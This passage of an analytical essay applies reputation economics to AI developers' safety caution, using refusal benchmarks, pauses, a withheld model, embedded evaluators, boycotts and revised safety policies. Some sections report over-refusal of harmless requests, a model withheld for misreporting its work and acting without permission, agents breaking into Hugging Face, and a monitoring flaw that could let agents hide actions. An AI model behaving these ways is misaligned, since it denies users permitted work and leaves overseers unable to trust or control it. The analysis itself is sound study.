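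The compromise can hold even if the audiences do not immediately see the same conduct. Bar-Isaac and Deb do not calculate how likely exposure must be, but their worked example allows a rough estimate. A developer that compromises on both products earns 2.4 per period, worth 24 in total. A strict developer that secretly gives each audience the product it likes best earns 2.5 in the first period, up to 4 in each later period while the audiences remain unaware, and 2 per period once they find out. If the chance of exposure is 20% per period, secrecy is worth about 25.6 and the developer abandons the compromise. At 30%, secrecy is worth about 23.9 and the developer keeps the compromise.

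If a period is a year, exposure within three or four years on average would be enough in this example. Leaks and lawsuits might expose a large contract that soon if many employees know about it. They are much less likely to expose a small change in a safeguard that only the developer and one satisfied customer discuss.

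## Whether outsiders can tell warranted caution from excess

Two audiences can see the same safeguard without being able to tell whether it was warranted. The mechanic's customers saw every repair but never learned whether the car had needed it, and the bad-reputation result depends on their not knowing. AI developers have shown caution in public since 2025. Their models refuse requests, their executives warn of danger, and in 2026 developers paused training and withheld a finished model. Outsiders can judge whether the caution was warranted much better in some of these cases than in others.

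### Refusals

Researchers test refusals with requests they have already classified as harmless or harmful. A model can then err by refusing a harmless request or by answering a harmful one.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology questions written by fifteen specialists, putting each question to each model ten times. Models should refuse to answer 398 of the questions for ordinary users and should answer the other 144. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and those it didn't answer were mostly about risky subjects.

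The strictest models in that test therefore also refused harmless questions most often. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports no such pattern among 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones was −0.03. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and answered 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still answered 11.7% of harmful ones. The two results are compatible because a poorly trained model can be bad at both tasks, and Marshall and colleagues see a trade-off only among models that already refuse most dangerous questions.

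Comparing models shows little about what happens when one developer adjusts its safeguards. To study that, Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, some weeks after the first run. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 protein-design requests. The requests come in sets of three that ask for the same work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.

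| Change | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May to July | 54.5% → 26.5% | moved by about 2 points or less | Marshall and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, May to July | 32.8% → 47.7% | moved by about 2 points or less | Marshall and colleagues |
| Grok 4.20, May to July | 19.8% → 32.0% | moved by about 2 points or less | Marshall and colleagues |
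| Claude Opus 4.8, May to July | 5.1% → 5.0% | moved by about 2 points or less | Marshall and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0% | 33.3% → 76.6% | Weidener and colleagues |

No developer in these cases traded one error for the other. Google halved Gemini's dangerous answers, and Gemini refused hardly any more harmless questions than before. GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive but not noticeably more useful on harmless questions, which they had seldom refused before. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused 23 more requests than Opus 4.6, and 21 of them concerned harmless proteins. The three models whose refusal rates changed in the first test ended closer together. They had refused between 45% and 80% of dangerous questions, and later refused between 52% and 74%. Bouvard and Levy's model would predict this convergence, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 also swapped places in the ranking, and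 four models are too few to test the prediction.

These measurements have limits. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and report meeting such refusals in their own work. Marshall's group, the nonprofit SecureBio, reviews part of Anthropic's risk reporting. The two tests also gave very different results for one model, Kimi K2.6, which refused 94.6% of the requests in *RefusalBench* but less than 30% of the dangerous questions in *BioTIER*. Differences in questions and scoring must account for this, so a customer who read only one test could badly misjudge the developer.

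Even so, outsiders can judge refusals fairly well when experts agree on the right answer. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI judges agreed closely about which harmless requests a model had refused, but much less about which answers were harmful. Outsiders can therefore test more easily whether a developer is paternalistic than whether it is reckless.

Outsiders have difficulty judging refusals of borderline requests, which is where bad-reputation models predict problems. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current language models refuse 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection. An expert who labels a borderline request is making a judgment without the information that only the developer has.

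The evidence on over-refusal fits an explanation based on cost at least as well as it fits the mechanic's model, which suggests that over-refusal could be a way of pandering to people who fear recklessness. A filter that blocks a whole subject costs less to build than one that can tell a request about a cancer target from one about a toxin. On one collection of borderline requests, a filter in front of Anthropic's Opus 5 made 73.7% of the refusals, and the model itself wrote the rest. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models gave the same kind of reason, a safety policy, which they take as a sign of a fixed filter rather than case-by-case reasoning. If a developer refuses both kinds of request because its filter can't tell them apart, it isn't hiding what it knows in order to pander.

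Anthropic also applies its strictest safeguards unevenly. Its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the dangerous questions in *BioTIER*, compared with more than 90% for most of its larger models. This gap fits a developer that matches safeguards to each model's capability better than one that mainly wants to look strict. The record over time is no clearer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less by default than their predecessors, although Opus 4.7 refused more on biology.

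A simple test could distinguish the two explanations. SecureBio publishes a tracker of how models treat its questions, so a developer can see which harmless ones its filter blocks. If the refusals are errors, a developer that learns of them should fix them once doing so is easy. A developer that keeps refusing questions it has accepted as harmless, especially on the products journalists watch most, would look much more like the mechanic.

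### Warnings

Outsiders have no test set against which to check a developer's warnings. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms it covers. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible" for a state "regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. In terms of Morris's model, Sacks was accusing Anthropic of being the biased adviser.

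He was answering an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Clark compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and argued that companies should be open about what they build and listen to people's concerns. Clark was asking readers to trust an insider's judgment, which is the kind of soft information Morris's model assumes.

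Readers disagreed. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company and that Amodei rebutted the claims while aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) attributed the attack to the company's principles. All of them had read the same essay, and each drew a conclusion that followed from his existing view of Anthropic. The model would predict this, but a few public figures with interests of their own can't show how much officials in general discount such warnings.

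Some of the evidence the essay lacked emerged the next year. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the end of September, the leading companies had signed a White House accord that commits them to independent auditors. Some officials evidently began to take the danger more seriously. They did not necessarily come to trust the people who had warned of it, because in Morris's model even a correct warning lowers trust. Listeners could also use a warning against the company that gave it, whether or not they believed it, as the Trump-allied think tank did when it cited Anthropic's in court.

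Morris's model fits Anthropic's next steps less well. It predicts that Anthropic would have softened its warnings if it cared enough about its standing with officials like Sacks. Anthropic's first replies stressed agreement with the administration, but in September 2026 its leadership urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman backed the idea. This has at least three ordinary explanations. Anthropic may have cared more about another audience that admired the warnings. It may have thought an accident would be so harmful that looking biased was the smaller risk. Or Sacks may have been right, since slower progress would suit a company that is already ahead.

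A developer's call for rules that bind everybody doesn't show whether its warnings are sincere. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would work for policies covering the whole industry "and not just one company", which a sincere developer and a scheming one could both want. Support for rules that bind the largest developers and exempt small ones would be a better sign of sincerity, because a company trying to hold back start-ups would gain nothing from them. Slowing down alone, before rivals agree to, would be stronger evidence still, because it is expensive for a developer that doesn't believe its own warnings.

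### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in August and September 2026. OpenAI's September pause covered work in which its top models use external tools, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. About a week later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of safety standards, according to the *New York Times*, as cited in Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

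The fullest account came from Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, in comments to the *Wall Street Journal* relayed by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. She said GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing long tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a balance between keeping a model within its limits and letting it become "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but it did not reach OpenAI's required level of safety.

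OpenAI disclosed the direction of the results but not, as far as the press reports show, the scores or the names of the two tests. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because OpenAI never released the model. Two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had worked inside OpenAI that summer, but they were reviewing its system for monitoring agents, not judging whether this model was fit for sale. For now, the decision is close to the mechanic's repair, because everyone can see what OpenAI decided but only OpenAI has seen the full evidence for it.

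Later events won't help much either. If OpenAI had released the model and it had caused an accident, the public would have learned that the release was a mistake. When a model is withheld, it causes no accidents whether or not it was dangerous, so the public learns little about whether the caution was warranted.

The *Journal* treated the decision as a rare case of a large developer giving up a release on safety grounds, and as one of the clearest signs that misbehaving agents could slow the industry. A cynic could take the announcement for advertising, since OpenAI made it the day before its annual developer conference and said the model was too capable at working alone to sell. The decision also did not clear the company of recklessness. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a "loss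 of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

OpenAI may well have withheld the model even if nobody had been watching. An assistant that misreports its own work and exceeds its permissions would annoy paying customers and might expose OpenAI to lawsuits, so ordinary quality control is enough to explain the decision. Reputation is needed to explain it only if OpenAI would have released the same model in a year with less public scrutiny.

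An outside tester could find out whether OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on a consistent standard by running the same tests on it, on GPT-6 Astra and on whatever OpenAI releases next. If the withheld model scores clearly worse than the others, the decision followed a standard. If OpenAI later releases a model with equally poor scores, once the summer's incidents have faded from public attention, the standard depended on that attention. It would also help to know whether OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, because a company afraid of an accident would restrict the model there too, while one afraid mainly of the public's reaction would not.

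### What embedded evaluators can check

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model inside the company. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to do embedded evaluations and OpenAI later chose it as an evaluator.

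Earlier outside tests were narrower. In August 2025 OpenAI published results from safety tests of their own that it and Anthropic had run on each other's models. A competitor has a strong reason to look for faults, so its failure to find any is some evidence that none exist. But the companies tested only public models, so the results provide no information about a paused training run.

Outside evaluators' terms of access have varied a great deal. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the summer review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking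 strict control over what evaluators could publish, although each had endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out far better terms for METR.

| Arrangement | Evaluators | What they can see | What they can publish |
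|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood, one researcher each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not reveal the redactions |
| Anthropic, first tier | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, top tier, from October 2026 | METR, six people | About what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Its own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize |
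| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo, six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the later terms. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

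Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four assessors, METR, Transluce and Goodfire among them, but argues that the program does not give them the employee-level access Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

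Could evaluators like these stop the collapse in the mechanic's model? In the earlier example, customers are 64% sure that the developer is paternalistic after it refuses four times in a row. Suppose that the fifth category really is dangerous, and that an evaluator checks a share q of such decisions and publishes its verdict before customers choose. If it confirms that the refusal was right, the belief stays at 64%, because honest and paternalistic developers would both have refused. If it doesn't check, the belief rises to 78% and the customers leave for good.

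With the earlier numbers (u = 1, w = 2 and δ = 0.9), answering the dangerous request gives the developer an average of 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7 per period. Refusing gives 0.1 + 0.9qV, where V is what it can expect if the evaluator confirms the refusal. In the next period the category is harmless half the time. The developer then answers, clears its name and earns 1 from that point on. Otherwise it is back where it started. So

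V = ½ × 1 + ½ × (0.1 + 0.9qV).

Refusing is the better choice only if q is above about 0.78. At δ = 0.99, the evaluator would have to check more than 98% of decisions. A few spot checks are not enough for an honest developer, and the more it values its future, the larger the share of its decisions that must be checked.

Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, doubts that anyone is near that level. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Apollo will also spend four months on its work, and a customer deciding whether to renew a contract may not wait for the report.

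For refusals this may not matter much, because an honest developer can win customers back if testers keep publishing what its models refuse. Public tests such as *BioTIER* already provide some of this information. Nothing comparable exists for pauses and withheld models, so evaluators inside the company are the main hope of judging them. These evaluators can also make a company's warnings more credible. If METR examines the evidence behind one of Anthropic's risk reports and agrees with it, an official no longer has to guess at Anthropic's motives.

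He does have to trust METR. The companies choose their own evaluators, and some evaluators have other ties to the companies. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Many nonprofit evaluators exist because their founders worry about AI, so an official who suspects developers of exaggeration may suspect these evaluators of it too.

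Most of the evaluators' assignments also look only for signs that a developer was too careless. Apollo is looking for covert misbehavior by models, and METR is looking at OpenAI for bad conduct and gaps in monitoring that the company missed. Nobody has asked these teams to report that a refusal was needless or a pause too long, although METR's reviews of risk reports could in principle find that a danger was overstated. These evaluations may therefore help clear a developer that customers suspect of recklessness, but they offer much less help to one suspected of excessive caution.

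## What each audience pays, and whether firms choose one

Even when outsiders can judge a developer's caution, the developer will keep a safeguard only if enough of its income depends on doing so. The worked example used invented figures for r, what the safety-seeking audience paid, and s, what the permissive audience paid. Nobody has measured either for an AI safeguard, but researchers have measured what happened to companies in other industries when one group of customers rewarded what another punished. Their figures give a rough idea of how large such payments are and how long they last.

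### Goya and Spotify

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food brand Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more Goya products. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022), Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu used household purchase records to measure the net effect. The data covered 33,486 households that had bought Goya at least once in 2019 or 2020, and the researchers matched each household to its county's presidential vote (Kellogg Insight, *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, 2023).

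After controlling for prices, the season and the pandemic, they found that Goya's sales rose by 22% over two weeks, but the gain had disappeared by the end of the third. Sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, while Latino customers bought as much as before. SciTechDaily also reports a modest boycott effect that lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties. News coverage gave the opposite impression, since only 18 of the more than 1,500 articles that named Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott.

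Goya's size helps to explain the result. Only about 7% of American households bought its products regularly, so only they could boycott it, whereas anyone could join the buycott. If one in a hundred of the other households had bought a tin of beans, Goya would have gained buyers equal to 13% of its regular ones. A small company therefore has more to gain from taking a side than a large one, and less to lose. Claude's gains in March 2026 may have looked larger for the same reason, since it was still a much smaller consumer product than ChatGPT.

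Habit also protected Goya, and it matters more for subscriptions. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young took his songs off Spotify because it would not restrict a podcast he accused of spreading COVID-19 misinformation. In *Spilling More Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), the Goya researchers tracked Spotify's subscribers using card payments from 1.56 million Americans. They found no effect on subscriber numbers or revenue in the eight weeks after the boycott began, and both kept growing at their earlier rate. They suggest that personal playlists make it harder to leave. A chatbot that has stored a user's documents and past conversations may be hard to leave for the same reason. The data covered only paying subscribers, so the researchers could have missed people leaving the free service.

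### Bud Light

Bud Light is the main counterexample to the view that boycotts fade. In April 2023 the beer brand worked with a transgender creator on a promotional post, and conservative media called for a boycott. In *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), Aljoscha Janssen, an economist at Singapore Management University, used a panel that records American households' shopping to compare 585 households that had regularly bought Bud Light with others that had not, before and after the boycott began. The regular buyers cut their Bud Light purchases by about 160 ounces a month, or 34 to 37%. They bought 70 to 90 ounces more of other beers, so rivals gained about half of what Bud Light lost.

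Janssen's sample included only existing buyers, so it could not show whether newcomers made up the loss. Market figures suggest that they did not. Bud Light's share of the money Americans spent on beer in stores fell from more than 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in the four weeks to 6 July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024), by the Goya researchers, puts the fall in sales over the first three months at 28% overall, about 32% in Republican counties and 22% in Democratic ones. Stores later gave the brand less shelf space, so even drinkers who had no view on the dispute bought less of it.

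No buycott offset the Bud Light boycott. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) attributes this to a statement by Brendan Whitworth, the brewer's American chief executive. Some LGBTQ advocates thought the company's response was too conciliatory toward its critics, according to Good Morning America, and the left became angry as well. "For now, everybody is mad," said Gerald Davis, who teaches at the University of Michigan.

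In Bouvard and Levy's model, a firm should move toward the audience that considers it more distant, and Bud Light seems to have tried this. Each audience in the model cares only about where the firm ends up, but Bud Light's customers may also have cared how it got there. A company that retreats under attack can look unreliable to one side without winning back the other. Although a single case cannot establish this, an AI developer that loosens a safeguard after public criticism might lose customers who want strict safeguards and gain little from those who want looser ones.

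Product features mattered as well. Light beers taste much alike, so drinkers can switch brands easily, and they often drink in company, where others can see the label. A chatbot is also easy to replace for casual questions, but few people see which one somebody uses.

### Tesla

Tesla lost far more than Bud Light, if the best-known estimate is right. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) tested whether Tesla's sales in Democratic and Republican counties diverged after October 2022, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter and became more openly partisan. They used monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in American counties from March 2020 to April 2025.

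A simple comparison would have been misleading because Tesla had previously been gaining ground faster in Democratic counties. The paper therefore uses two methods. One assumes the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The other compares Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same county, and assumes that every buyer Tesla lost bought one of those instead.

| October 2022 to April 2025 | Earlier trend continued | Compared with other electric and hybrid cars |
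|---|---|---|
| Sales Tesla lost | 1.02 million | 1.26 million |
| As a share of the cars it did sell | 67% | 83% |
| Sales rivals gained | 1.00 million | 1.26 million (assumed equal to Tesla's loss) |
| As a share of the cars rivals sold | 17% | 22% |

The effect grew with time, and by the first quarter of 2025 Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without it. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that some industry analysts doubt this. The estimates imply that Tesla would otherwise have sold more than a million cars a year, but its American sales peaked at around 671,000 in 2023. Kenneth Gillingham replied that the company could have managed the higher output. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and estimates further from 2022 depend more on trends that might have changed anyway.

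Musk's new admirers did not make up the loss. The share of Republicans with a positive view of him rose from 30% in August 2021 to 75% in March 2025, according to NBC's polls. Yet in a March 2025 survey, only 3% of Republican voters said Musk was a reason they owned or would consider a Tesla, while 7% said he put them off. Among Democratic voters, 71% said he put them off.

The registration data cannot separate the two parties' responses, so Gillingham and colleagues assumed that Republicans did not respond and checked this against the survey. The assumption could make their estimate too low by 8% or too high by 5%. For the gains to cancel the losses, Musk would have had to attract Republicans roughly three quarters as strongly as he repelled Democrats, and nothing in the survey is close to that.

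### What a typical firm gains or loses

These cases became famous because something unusual happened. Conway and Boxell (2023), in *Consuming Values*, used records from a large payment card company to study 117 occasions when firms took controversial social stances. They predicted each cardholder's views with a model trained on more than 30 million people who had given to political or charitable causes. They used spending at thousands of other firms to estimate what people would have spent without the stance.

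After a firm took a widely known stance, the customers who most agreed with it spent 19% more at the firm in the following month, and those who most disagreed spent 11% less. Both responses shrank but were still detectable a year later. A firm with only these two kinds of customer would gain revenue from the stance if more than 37% of its sales came from those who agreed. A stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about raised revenue by 3% on average in the first month, and the later gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

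That average makes taking a stance look better than it generally is, because firms choose their stances, and Conway and Boxell found that they tend to take the side their own customers favor. Wang and Lu (2023), in *Corporate Political Positioning and Sales*, partly avoid this problem by studying a large American retail brand whose politics became public against its will. Its sales rose by 17.1% compared with a similar brand, and rose more in places where local politics matched its own. The gain came from a change in who shopped there, not from customers buying more per visit. Other research that Conway and Boxell review found net losses, such as fewer visits to Walmart after its statement on gun control.

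These percentages are much smaller than the losses in the models. In the worked example (r = 10, c = 2 and δ = 0.9), the developer keeps its safeguard as long as c ≤ δ(r − s). That condition applies if loosening the safeguard loses all of r, the safety-seeking audience's money. If only 11% of that money left, the developer would lose 1.1 in each later period. That is too little to justify spending 2 on the safeguard, so it would loosen even if the permissive audience paid nothing extra. With no extra payment, it would keep the safeguard only if more than about 22% of the money left for good. A loss on Bud Light's scale, around 35%, would be enough, but the developer would still loosen if the permissive audience paid about 1.3 more per period.

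Customers might react more strongly to a developer's safeguards than to a brewer's politics, because a bank loses money if its chatbot starts helping fraudsters, while a drinker who disagrees with an advertisement loses nothing. The boycott evidence is therefore a better guide to customers who object on principle than to those who fear harm to themselves. Sales figures also leave out a developer's employees, who are part of its safety-seeking audience.

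### xAI and the market for fewer restrictions

xAI tested how much the permissive audience would pay. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, after its main rivals were established, and from the beginning it advertised its model, Grok, as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. For a newcomer with few customers to offend, this was a sensible choice by Goya's arithmetic.

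In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on the social network X. Grok's instructions had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted posts and apologized. Within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Grok's permissiveness is unlikely to have earned xAI the contract, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were stricter, received contracts with the same ceiling at that stage.

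Civilian buyers were more hesitant. *Wired* reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, dropped Grok from a planned offer after the Hitler posts. The scandal delayed the sale by a few weeks, and in September 2025 the GSA signed an agreement with xAI at 42 cents per agency. At that price, the agreement was worth more to xAI as a way into government than as revenue.

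The second scandal, which began around New Year 2026, was more serious. Users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available.

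Investors and the Pentagon did not pull back from xAI. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. In February, according to press reports, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic was refusing.

xAI's gains among ordinary users are harder to measure. The company claimed about 600 million monthly users for X and Grok together, a number that mostly reflects the size of X. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of American chatbot use rose during the January scandal, but publicity, new features or promotion on X could have caused the rise. No study has separated these factors from users' preference for fewer restrictions, the way the Tesla study separates politics from other influences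 on sales.

The limits that X then placed on Grok suggest that law was the main restraint. X first restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. A few days later it stopped everyone from using that account to edit real people into revealing clothing, and it blocked the creation of such images of real people in jurisdictions where they are illegal. A company worried mainly about disgusted customers would have had little reason to block creation only where it was illegal. The worldwide ban on editing could reflect concern about either law or customers.

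### Promises that depend on rivals

Two of xAI's competitors loosened published safety commitments without any scandal. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it handles severe risks from its models. A new clause allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

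The reasoning is that restraint by one company achieves less once a comparable system is available elsewhere. Critics can answer that if a firm may lower its standards when a rival does, every firm has less reason to be the first to show restraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, but he was objecting to a different part of the revision, which covered tests of fine-tuned models.

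Anthropic's change was larger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had set out the protections required at each level of dangerous capability. Under the old rule, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. If it lacked a significant lead over its rivals, Anthropic no longer promised to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the appendix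 on competitors.

An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside the company, defended it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, outsiders were wrong to treat the policy as a binding promise.

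In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. He says the commitments it abandoned include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. A LessWrong commenter on the essay asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand, since only a prediction on record could count as evidence that he had been right.

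In reputation theory, both reactions matter less than those of people who had trusted the pledge. Yudkowsky already lacked that trust, so Anthropic lost none when he criticized it. The penalty would have to come from customers, staff or investors who believed in the pledge and behaved differently once it was gone.

There is no clear sign that Anthropic was penalized for revising its policy. The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and the surge in Claude sign-ups followed within two weeks. Most of the new users had probably heard of the Pentagon dispute but not of the revised policy. Anthropic was visibly rewarded for a simple, public refusal and went largely unpunished for dropping a complicated pledge about future training. The permissive audience did not reward the change either, since the Pentagon excluded the company days later. OpenAI's clause drew even less notice,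 and ChatGPT kept adding users.

One reason may be that both changes at first affected only what the companies said they would do. Customers can notice when a chatbot stops refusing a request, but a promise to pause matters only when the danger arises. The training pauses of August and September 2026, which came after both changes, show that a developer may still stop without an unconditional promise to do so. They don't show whether either company would have stopped for longer under such a promise.

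The conditional promises also fit *A Reputation for Honesty*, because a developer that says it may loosen its safeguards if rivals do can keep its word, whereas one that promised to pause whatever happened might break it. Safety-seeking customers then learn more about what the developer will do but get less protection. Whether they are better off depends on whether they had believed the stronger promise and whether the developer would have kept it.

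### Whether firms pick a side

Outside AI, most firms that speak up seem to side with their existing customers. In Conway and Boxell's data, the best predictors of which side a firm takes are its customers' and employees' views and whether it is publicly or privately owned. The personal views of its chief executive and board predict little. Goya and Tesla were exceptions. Before Unanue's remarks, Goya had the most Democratic-leaning customers of 300 leading packaged-goods brands, and Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to buy a Tesla. Leaders can act against their own best customers when they answer to no outside shareholders, like the chief executive of family-owned Goya, or dominate their firms' public image, like Musk.

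In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, a firm that is not watched by both audiences at once may do better by giving up one of them. No leading AI developer has clearly done this. Anthropic kept negotiating with the Pentagon after the formal designation, and OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract but amended it to reassure users. xAI came closest, but it added limits when regulators objected.

Developers have mostly offered one set of terms to the public and another to selected customers instead of choosing one audience. Customers may still punish a developer for what it supplies to others, as the people who deleted ChatGPT in March 2026 did. But evidence from boycotts suggests this anger usually passes within weeks unless stores, employees or business customers turn it into longer-lasting pressure.

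Comparing the companies' results does not show which strategy earns more. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer and then raised a record sum from public investors, while xAI kept the Pentagon and also raised billions. Demand for every leading model was growing so fast that it would hide a 10% gain or loss from taking a side. A useful comparison would follow the same customers before and after a change, as Janssen's study does, and include business contracts, which bring in more money per customer than app downloads.

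### Rewards, rivals, laws and threats

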